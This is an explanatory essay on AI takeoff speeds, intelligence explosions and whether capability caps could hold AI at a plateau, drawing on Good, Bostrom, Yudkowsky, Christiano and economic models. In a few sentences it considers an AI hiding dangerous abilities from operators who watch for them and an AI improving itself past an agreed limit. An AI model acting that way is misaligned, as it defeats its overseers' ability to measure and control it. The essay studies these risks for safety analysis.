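# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and whether AI can be held at a safe plateau

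## What do takeoff, human level and plateau mean?

AI takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far more capable than any person. Some forecasters expect it to last days or months, some expect decades, and some doubt that it would run its full course. Stopping partway is a tempting idea, because AI at some intermediate level might do research, write software and run a good part of the economy while people could still control it. Whether people could hold AI at that level depends a great deal on what "takeoff", "human level" and "plateau" mean, and each term is used in several ways.

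The classic argument that AI would not stop by itself comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in a piece written in 1965 for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good calls a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the passage in full.

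Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But the idea of stopping comes from a threshold in his argument, the point at which machines take over the design work and people no longer set the pace of progress. If the danger lies beyond that threshold, people could build AI to a level short of it, take the benefits, and go no further.

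### How fast is fast?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to strongly superintelligent. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes him defining strong superintelligence as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists his categories: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to react.

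The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a coarser scale than Bostrom's. They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. An eight-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on theirs. Their division between months and years is more useful for asking whether a takeoff can be stopped partway, because a legislature or treaty conference can do much more in several years than the very little it can do in several months.

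The definitions also differ on when takeoff ends. For Bostrom, it ends when AI outstrips all of humanity put together. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, it ends when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or, alternatively, when AI does almost all economically productive work. AI could reach that alternative endpoint years after it becomes capable of the work, because people would still have to build the robots and reorganise the firms. Two writers could therefore agree on every event of the next twenty years and still give different lengths for the takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also reports a more basic objection to using clock time, which is that takeoff should be measured by the work needed to align AI systems, that is, to make them do what people intend. A year with many capable people working on the problem would then count for more than a year with few. That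 seems right, but alignment work is harder to measure than time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that needs no judgement about machine intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A companion version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, because an economy growing 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval, followed by a larger one. He expects this to happen, and he and Yudkowsky debated that forecast at length in 2021. The test shows whether the world spends some years with powerful, widely used AI that is not yet overwhelming before the fastest part of takeoff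 begins.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a weakness in this test. AI can advance steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate revenue reaches roughly $1.4 trillion after three years, a little over one per cent of world output, and roughly $95 trillion after six, close to all of today's world output. If the rest of the economy stays flat, the first one-year doubling of output is under way before any four-year doubling is complete. The takeoff therefore counts as fast under Christiano's test, although the growth rate of AI never changed. This deserves little trust as a forecast, and the AI Futures Project itself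 calls the extrapolation a bit silly because every earlier technology sector eventually levelled off. But it shows how a measure of output can miss years of steady AI progress.

People also confuse a takeoff's speed with its smoothness and its starting date. In two invented histories, AI has to become about a thousand times more productive at research to get from human level to superintelligence. In the first, takeoff begins in 2045 and productivity doubles smoothly every two weeks, so the passage takes ten doublings, or twenty weeks. In the second, takeoff begins in 2028 with a sudden fourfold leap. Another leap follows every three years, with no progress in between, and the fifth completes the thousandfold gain in 2040, twelve years after the start. The smooth takeoff is much faster than the one made of jumps, even though it starts seventeen years later.

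*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers take "slow" to mean "a long way off", when the gradual scenario may well arrive sooner because weaker AI systems are already useful enough to speed up research on their successors. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. These words describe the shape of the curve well, and shape matters to anyone who hopes to stop partway, because a sharp jump could carry AI past the intended level in one step. But they don't describe how long takeoff lasts, and a smooth takeoff could still leave only twenty weeks to make decisions.

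### Human level is a region

Bostrom measures takeoff from "roughly human level", which is an imprecise starting point because AI abilities improve at different rates. A system can write code faster and better than most programmers and still have poor judgement about which experiment to run, so there may be no single day when it first matches people at everything.

Forecasts show how wide the human-level region is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, discuss a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap comes from deployment, since employers must install the machines before all labour is automated. But wording alone can shift answers by ten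 to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues use a weaker definition than either survey question, requiring only systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

Because of this confusion, the AI Futures Project mostly drops the term "artificial general intelligence" and defines narrower milestones. Two of them are especially useful for thinking about a plateau.

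An **Automated Coder** can do all the coding work of a company that is building advanced AI. A system qualifies if it could replace every human coder in a present-day AI project, using up to five per cent of the project's computing power, and the project would run as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI to help them. The system need not be good at law or medicine. It also need not have research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from their results, so people could still be doing that work.

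A **top-expert-dominating AI** (in full, "top-human-expert-dominating AI") is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI meets the project's test for this if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. The test fits the definition loosely, since most remote jobs do not require the best expert in the world. The project also says that the step in its model from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough.

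A proposal to "hold AI at human level" could mean stopping at either of these milestones, which are quite different. At the Automated Coder, people still decide what AI research to do. At top-expert-dominating AI, people are still better at hardly any mental work. The time between them could be short. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gives a 30 per cent chance that the whole way from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it takes less than three. (The project sets superintelligence beyond both milestones, at the point where the gap between AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.) Those figures rest partly on intuition. The model alone, with his settings, gave 26 and 43 per cent, and he raised both, in part because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.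 His forecast still leaves a 40 per cent chance of three years or more, so he takes both a fast and a slow takeoff seriously.

### Two ways to level off

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if machines can design better machines, each improvement may be harder than the one before, as researchers in many industries have found. Progress may also be slowed by a lack of things that clever machines cannot quickly supply, such as computing power for experiments, good data, or human labour for the parts of research that AI does badly. There might even be a hard limit on what AI models can do, in which case algorithms could keep getting more efficient without making the models more capable.

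In a natural plateau, AI progress slows because further gains become too hard, whether or not anyone wants it to slow. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff fizzles out after AI has taken over AI research, and reaching superintelligence takes more computing power. "Plateau" is a slightly loose term, because in most of these scenarios AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The slowdown may also be temporary. If it is caused by a shortage of chips, new chip factories would end it.

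In a deliberate plateau, people could advance AI further but choose not to. They would usually do this through a capability cap, a rule against building or running systems above a stated level. Since capability is hard to measure, the rule might refer to a proxy such as the computing power used in training. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI *could* do as well as people at the same cost and research that AI actually does. Regulation or slow adoption can maintain a gap between the two. A deliberate plateau means maintaining that gap on purpose, or not building the next system even though people have the means.

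A natural plateau needs no enforcement, but nobody chooses its height, and it might come well above the level at which AI becomes dangerous. People choose the height of a deliberate plateau, but it lasts only as long as everyone able to break it refrains. From outside, the two can look alike for a while. If the best AI systems hardly improve for a year after a cap comes into force, the cap may be working, or developers may have run into difficulties that would have stopped them anyway. In the second case, the cap has not yet been tested, and its supporters could easily trust it too much.

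### What exactly stays level?

"Holding AI at a plateau" can refer to a single finished system, to the best system that one developer or country has, or to the best system in the world. "The frontier" usually means the most capable systems at a given time, whether in a company, a country or the world. A developer can hold one system at a plateau while its own frontier advances, and the world's frontier can advance even if one company or country holds its own in place.

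Suppose a company finishes an Automated Coder in January and freezes it, with no further training or other changes, so in December it can do exactly what it could in January. That system has stayed at a plateau. But the company has used ten thousand copies of it to write code for a successor, finished in the autumn. The company's frontier has advanced, and the frozen system did much of the work on the successor. In the case Good described, an ultraintelligent machine likewise designs other machines and never has to alter itself. An intelligence explosion could run through a series of systems, none of which changed after it was built.

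Now suppose the company gives up the successor and its government binds every other developer in the country to the same limit, so the national frontier stops advancing. A developer abroad, some months behind, is under no such limit. It finishes its own Automated Coder and goes on to build top-expert-dominating AI. The first country is still at its plateau, but far more capable AI now exists elsewhere. The plateau protects against the country's own developers losing control of something they would otherwise have built, but it doesn't directly protect against a more capable system that someone else controls.

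Only a limit on the world's frontier deals with both dangers. It is also the most demanding limit, because every developer able to exceed it has to comply, including any that works in secret. Plan A, one of five plans in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, works at this scale. Even under a successful limit, developers who are behind could keep improving their systems until they reached the permitted level, so the number of systems at that level would grow. A worldwide halt to training would not stop the frontier from advancing if individual systems can still gain abilities after training, for example from better tools or more computing power per task.

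## Why might a system close to runaway self-improvement be unstable?

Some researchers doubt that people could hold AI just short of an intelligence explosion, because a small improvement near that point might start one. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. In September 2021, he described where he thinks the danger begins in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who funds work on AI risk.

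Tallinn pictured the space of possible AI systems as ground with a pit in it, where moving down means becoming more capable. A system that gets close enough to the pit is bound to fall in. The two men settled on names for three stages. The **slide** is a stretch on which an AI method becomes more capable as people scale it up, for example with more computing power or longer training. The **edge** is the point past which the system can keep improving without people. The **fall** is the rapid improvement that follows, ending in superintelligence.

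Yudkowsky distinguishes scaling from self-improvement, and says scaling might raise capability a great deal before any self-improvement begins. He does not claim to know how fast a system would move toward runaway self-improvement, but he does claim that it would get there if it kept moving for long enough. He also expects methods that scale easily to produce interesting results before methods that are hard to scale, so the first impressive AI is likely to be one that people can easily scale further.

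Yudkowsky uses the mathematician John von Neumann to estimate how capable a system must be for runaway self-improvement. He thinks that if von Neumann could think at very high speed, read his own source code and try out changes on copies of himself, he could very likely improve himself to superintelligence, though von Neumann might hesitate for fear of damaging his own goals. Yudkowsky is confident about systems well above von Neumann's level and steadily less sure about those further below it. People noticeably less clever than von Neumann might manage it, and so might an AI that was in some sense dumber than a human, if its parts were easier to test separately than a brain's. He warns against treating this uncertainty as a safety margin, since being unsure whether a weaker system would improve itself this way is very different from knowing that it wouldn't.

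On this view, a top-expert-dominating AI would be at or past the threshold for runaway self-improvement. An Automated Coder could be on either side of it, since it may lack research taste.

Yudkowsky expected the slide to take months, or maybe a couple of years. When Tallinn asked whether the fall would last days or weeks, Yudkowsky said only that he did not expect it to take years. As he pointed out, these predictions are hard to check because anyone can choose a convenient date for the start of the slide. If it began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, it has lasted about six years, much longer than he predicted. But he also expected that if a slide dragged on, a method that scales better would start a new one, so the years since GPT-3 could be several slides in a row.

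### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky did not write the argument out as a list, but it needs four premises:

1. Small pushes raise capability. A push might be more computing power, a longer run, or a change that the system makes to itself.
2. Past the edge, gains feed themselves, so capability keeps rising with no further pushes from outside.
3. Nobody knows where the edge is.
4. Somebody keeps pushing.

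If all four are true, an AI system close to runaway self-improvement will eventually enter it, and nobody will know in advance which change will trigger it.

The claim that small pushes raise capability has the best support. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that improve with more computing power. He thought GPT-3 lacked this property and expected advanced AI to look more like MuZero. Language models have since gained this property, and newer ones solve harder problems when they have longer to reason.

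People disagree much more about whether gains beyond that point would lead to further gains. Yudkowsky says in the same conversation that an AI significantly above human intelligence in all respects would obviously tend to foom, because it could look over its own code and see many possible improvements. One participant replied that it might see only marginal ones, since today's learning algorithms may already be close to the best possible, but considered this plausible rather than likely. Yudkowsky's claim also depends on the phrase "in all respects". He accepts that in principle there could be a superhuman engineer of proteins and tiny machines that is worse than a person at psychological manipulation, and corrigible enough (accepting of correction from the people in charge of it) not to want to improve itself. He is very pessimistic about anyone managing to build such a system, but its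 possibility means that capability far above human level in one field does not necessarily lead to runaway self-improvement.

The premise that somebody will keep making the system more powerful matters most to whether a plateau can hold. The other three premises describe a dangerous level of capability, but they could all be true even if everyone stopped well short of it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that anyone can make more powerful by adding computers, during a period when making it much more powerful would kill everyone. In his example, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run theirs, but France gives its copy to three French companies. Even if the first three groups to get the system hold back, he expects the fourth to make it much more powerful. He thinks the first developer would have between three months and two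 years before somebody else caught up.

This is a claim about governments and companies, so knowledge of machine learning does little to settle it. It also concerns the world's frontier, whereas the claims about pushes and self-feeding gains can be true of a single system. However, the "somebody" could be the AI itself. If a system can modify itself and has reasons to do so, an agreement among people to stop pushing isn't enough.

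Yudkowsky argues that stopping well short of runaway self-improvement would leave AI too weak to matter, by which he means too weak to stop other people from building something worse. He thinks an AI powerful enough to stop them would also be powerful enough to start runaway self-improvement if somebody let it run for longer. But that is a very demanding standard of usefulness. AI that helps to design medicines or run a tax office would be worth having even if it could not stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and it might be far from runaway self-improvement. AI that writes software is more worrying, because writing software is part of building AI.

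### Fermi's reactor

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a blog post from November 2008, Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of an edge with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1, each generation of splits is larger than the last until something stops the growth.

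Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the radiation would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times, before he shut the pile down. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, puts *k* at about 1.0006 with all the absorbers removed.

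A nuclear pile with a *k* of 0.9994 is almost identical to one with a *k* of 1.0006, but the chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been wrong. Similarly, an AI just short of runaway self-improvement could look as manageable as the smaller pile, and one more modest improvement could change its behaviour entirely.

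The pile's reaction took two minutes to double because some of the neutrons were delayed. Most of the neutrons from a splitting uranium atom come out immediately, but about 0.65 per cent come out later, as the fragments decay. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Without the late neutrons, a generation in a pile like Fermi's would last roughly a thousandth of a second. The reaction would then have doubled about every 1.2 seconds, and all fourteen doublings would have taken sixteen seconds.

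These delayed neutrons give operators a narrow band in which growth is slow enough to control. If *k* rises more than about 0.65 per cent above 1, the immediate neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves and the delay no longer helps. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this band as the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion, and Fermi used less than a tenth of it.

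### Reactors stay near the edge every day

The reactor analogy weakens the case that AI cannot be held close to runaway self-improvement, because people routinely hold reactors at criticality. A power reactor running steadily has a *k* of 1, and hundreds of them run like that for months at a time. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reports in its opening sentence that people started a self-sustaining chain reaction and controlled it.

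"Unstable" can therefore mean either that nobody could hold the system in place or, more weakly, that it won't stay in place if left alone, so that holding it takes active control that works faster than the system grows. Reactors are unstable at most in the weaker sense. On the morning of Fermi's experiment, an automatic emergency rod shut the pile down before it reached criticality.

Whether AI could be controlled in the same way depends first on time. A company can stop a training run in minutes if it notices the problem and wants to stop, but control is slowest for the world's frontier as a whole, where it matters most. A fall lasting several weeks could therefore be slow enough for one developer to control but much too fast for a treaty organisation.

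Control also requires measurement. Fermi's team took measurements throughout construction so that the pile would not reach its critical size by accident. Smyth reports that the pile worked when only partly complete, which showed that earlier experiments had given values of *k* that were too low. The team had therefore overestimated the critical size when it designed the pile, and it discovered the error safely because the neutron counts showed the pile nearing that size as it grew.

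AI developers have no equivalent of a neutron counter. In 2008, Yudkowsky called his own analogy inexact because neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas a self-improving AI must find a new improvement each time. He therefore did not expect its growth to be smooth or easy to calculate. Unlike uranium, a capable AI might also work out that its operators were watching for dangerous abilities and hide them.

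A third difference is the feedback. Engineers can design a reactor so that overheating slows the chain reaction. In AI the feedback could go the other way, because a more capable system may be better at AI research, which would raise its equivalent of *k*. Or research may get harder so quickly that *k* falls.

Fermi's pile in Chicago had no containment building, it was in the middle of a major city, and high school dropouts stacked the blocks. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says it was safe anyway because Fermi knew the rules in advance. (Even good physicists can be wrong about such rules. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times the expected yield because its designers thought one form of lithium in it would do nothing.) If nobody had understood the pile, the supplement argues, the scientists' failure to agree on the danger point would have been a reason to stop adding bricks.

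I think this argument is right as far as it goes, but it supports a plateau well short of runaway self-improvement. It rules out a plan to get as close to that point as possible and stop there.

### Why didn't evolution go over the edge?

The main evidence that there is a threshold for runaway self-improvement comes from human beings. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our genetic material, and our ancestors split from theirs only a few million years ago, yet people have landed machines on Mars. Yudkowsky guesses in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that one mental improvement led to the next in the human line, a sequence that never started in chimpanzees. In his account, modelling other people helped our ancestors to model themselves, which helped with language, which led to politics and more pressure to outwit each other.

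Tallinn accepts most of this but objects that if there were a steep slope just beyond human intelligence, humans should already have gone down it. Natural selection would strongly favour a superintelligence that made as many copies of itself as possible. Yet the human line has stayed near the edge for at least ten thousand generations, which suggests that the slope there is not very steep. He adds that AI itself has been on the slope for years, if not decades. He offers both points as evidence with many confounders, not as guarantees.

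Yudkowsky suggested several reasons why evolution did not take humans further. The evolutionary rewards may have run out before humans reached the point where further progress became easy. People who invent things like science capture little of the value they create, so the incentive to go further is weak. Or perhaps humans are already entering runaway improvement by building AI. He granted that evolution's failure to go further is a hint worth taking seriously.

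Other readers of the exchange objected that ten thousand generations, at 25 years each, last only 250,000 years, which is a short time for evolution. One also suggested that culture had taken over from genes, because a useful new custom can spread through a tribe within a few generations.

The objection counts against a very sharp threshold for runaway self-improvement, but it is weak evidence about AI. No human has been able to copy themselves, edit the copy, and keep it if it was smarter. Yudkowsky gives von Neumann exactly these abilities before he expects runaway self-improvement.

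### How wide is the human range?

Tallinn also doubts Yudkowsky's long-held view that the distance between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. If that view is right, AI should pass through the human range almost at once, leaving hardly any time to stop at human level. But AI took decades to get from the level of the weakest human board game players to that of the strongest. And von Neumann did not take over the world, even though he seemed to be in a different class from nearly everyone around him.

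In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Yudkowsky calls AlphaGo's one loss the best argument for what he would consider a relatively slow takeoff. If the range of human skill were negligible, a quickly improving program should have gone from losing every game to winning every game, with little chance of playing a champion while he could still win a game.

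A wide range of human ability would make a plateau easier to reach, because developers would have room to stop at a chosen level within it. But the width of that range is little evidence about what happens above it. Go programs also did not design their successors, so their progress shows how AI moves through human levels when people do the research.

### Would weaker versions give a warning?

Paul Christiano objects that weaker versions of each advance come first, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is excellent at it. Companies will build the mediocre version because it is useful, and the world will have time to see what is coming. He argues that evolution produced humans abruptly because it was not selecting for general intelligence. An industry that is trying to build it will build crude versions first, much as engineers built propeller planes before jets.

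Yudkowsky accepts that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is excellent at it, but he disputes how long the gap will be. He compares this to the first critical nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour earlier and produced very little power at that point. Humans went from being poor at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time by evolutionary standards. Scaled to the pace of AI development, he thinks the gap between mediocre and excellent self-improvement might be a month, or even an hour. He also argues that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have close to 95 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world.

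Christiano wanted a prediction that he and Yudkowsky could check, and they found one. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. This should make a neutral observer favour Yudkowsky's forecasting over Christiano's about four times as strongly as before. But Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal score a year earlier, so the weaker version did come first, which gives Christiano some support too. One mathematics contest doesn't settle how AI research will go.

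A year's warning is useful only if people act on it. Yudkowsky expects that they won't, and points out how little American institutions changed after Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans. He could not think of a history book in which events were slow and messy, well-meaning people had many chances to influence them, and everything turned out fine. A reader suggested the ozone hole and the Y2K computer bug as counterexamples. The ozone hole is more relevant because governments agreed to end production of useful and profitable chemicals, although industry found substitutes.

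### One project or many?

Yudkowsky's longest-standing opponent on this subject is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their arguments, most of which date from 2008. Hanson objects that progress comes from many small innovations by many contributors, who buy, copy and build on each other's work. He thinks a single project that improved itself would still be a small part of that process and would be unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else combined.

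A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argued that the reactor story counted against its author, Yudkowsky. Fermi used an established theory to make a precise prediction, and neither side of the AI debate had a measurement comparable to his *k*. But the reader thought Hanson was closer to Fermi's position because he had an established theory, while Yudkowsky was warning that something unexpected might upset it. Another reader replied that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, which is much weaker support than Fermi's physics.

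By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted. Simple designs had generalised widely and improved quickly with more computing power. This is evidence against the idea that AI needs a vast stock of separate small innovations. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's claim about contributors, because the computing power came from outside the AI systems, through a worldwide chip industry, and several companies have built systems of similar ability within months of each other.

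If Hanson is right, a single developer or careless experiment is less likely to set off runaway self-improvement. But a cap would then have to restrain many contributors, and the field as a whole could still accelerate even if no single project did.

### Half-capable systems

Yudkowsky is more open to the possibility of a pause partway than his reputation suggests. He told Tallinn that his models allow but don't require a world in which "weird half-able AGIs" (artificial general intelligences) affect the Earth for an extended period. He is confident about systems well past the point where self-improvement becomes runaway, and claims to know much less about what happens before it.

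In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says that in 2008 he thought AI would need to improve itself to make rapid gains. By 2021 he could imagine people scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, and the system then staying at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before runaway self-improvement began. He was not sure this would help. The system would still become more powerful whenever somebody added more computers, and the people who had it would need to make it safe before another group scaled up its own.

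## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it level off?

Fermi had an equation that let him calculate in advance which layer would make his reactor critical. Nobody has an equation that good for AI research, but several people have written simpler ones that show what runaway self-improvement would depend on.

The simplest comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a blog post about his chapter on takeoff, gives it as:

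rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once an AI does most of the work on its own improvement, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Suppose that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the added difficulty cancels out the added effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes less time than the last.

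MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom calls his equations "intended for illustration only". In one of his curves, the difficulty of improving the AI stays constant and its intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months, which can only happen if the effort put into improving it grows faster than in proportion to its intelligence. Bostrom adds that even if the difficulty had been constant until then, it would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing.

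*Superintelligence 6* objects that Bostrom has little evidence that AI will be easy to improve. His main reasons are that an AI could draw on spare hardware and existing material to learn from, but it can use these up only once, and developers may have done so already. His case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on an enormous increase in the effort put into improving AI, so it matters how much extra research a better AI adds.

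### Two loops and three regimes

Cunningham and colleagues replace intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to measure. Efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system to a given capability. The researchers model how the speed of new efficiency gains changes as efficiency rises. They measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

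If human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed, progress accelerates when the total elasticity of new gains with respect to existing efficiency is above 1. An elasticity of 1 means that yearly gains double when efficiency doubles, which keeps the growth rate constant. For example, if efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year, it is growing at 10 per cent. When it reaches 200, it has to rise by 20 a year to keep growing at that rate. Growth speeds up if the yearly gains have more than doubled by then, and slows down if they have less than doubled.

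The total feedback is the sum of two loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones. They may help by giving researchers something to build on, or hinder because the easy discoveries have already been made. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the core loop is the product of the strengths of these two steps. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of new efficiency gains by 0.6%, the strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

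The three examples below are invented, one for each regime. They all have the same self-feedback loop, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in each. They differ only in how much a more capable AI adds to research.

| Regime | Self-feedback loop | Core loop | Total | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |
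| Steady | 0.2 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Accelerating | 0.2 | 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the same threshold. If the speed of improvement rises as a power of capability, capability becomes infinite by a finite date when the exponent is above 1, but not when it is 1 or less. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before that date, though it could still describe a large part of the rise.

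In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, the self-feedback elasticity has been well below 1. Acceleration in AI therefore depends on the core loop, which Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate is still too weak to cause it.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate for a while, but even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have little room to continue. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the performance possible, further work can at most double it.

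Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example of how algorithms may depend on computing power, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. If that computing power stopped growing, capability would eventually level off, however much the algorithms improved. But more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, so progress could accelerate even if the research loops were too weak to do it alone. These economic loops are slower, because somebody has to build the chips and the data centres.

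### An explosion on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could accelerate without new hardware. They start from the point at which AI can do every task in AI research, and they hold the stock of computers constant. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress under those conditions, driven by better algorithms, training methods, data and tools.

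Self-improvement can accelerate even on fixed hardware, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers that trained a leading system in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach the millions within a few years. Each gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more copies, which find the next gain sooner.

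Their toy model measures research in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so that the second takes three, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings slow down if each needs more than twice as much work as the one before, and speed up if each needs less than twice as much.

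Eth and Davidson summarise this in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an *r* of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and by the formula all later doublings would finish within three months of the start. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, these values of *r* correspond to total elasticities of about 0.57 and 1.67. The threshold for acceleration is 1 on both scales.

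Even in the scenario where self-improvement fizzles out, progress is fast at first. Starting from AI that can already do all AI research, software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. A country that counted on diminishing returns to protect it would have very little time to respond, because they would do little to slow this early progress.

The toy model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do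 at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that only people can do, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without adding research labour.

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires that each doubling of the total research done more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the maximum amount of research that the remaining human tasks allow. A surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other, which adds a requirement that the toy model leaves out. People keep a share of the research tasks throughout, but progress can still explode if that share shrinks quickly enough. His equations imply that if people reserved a fixed share of essential tasks for themselves, progress would continue but could not keep accelerating.

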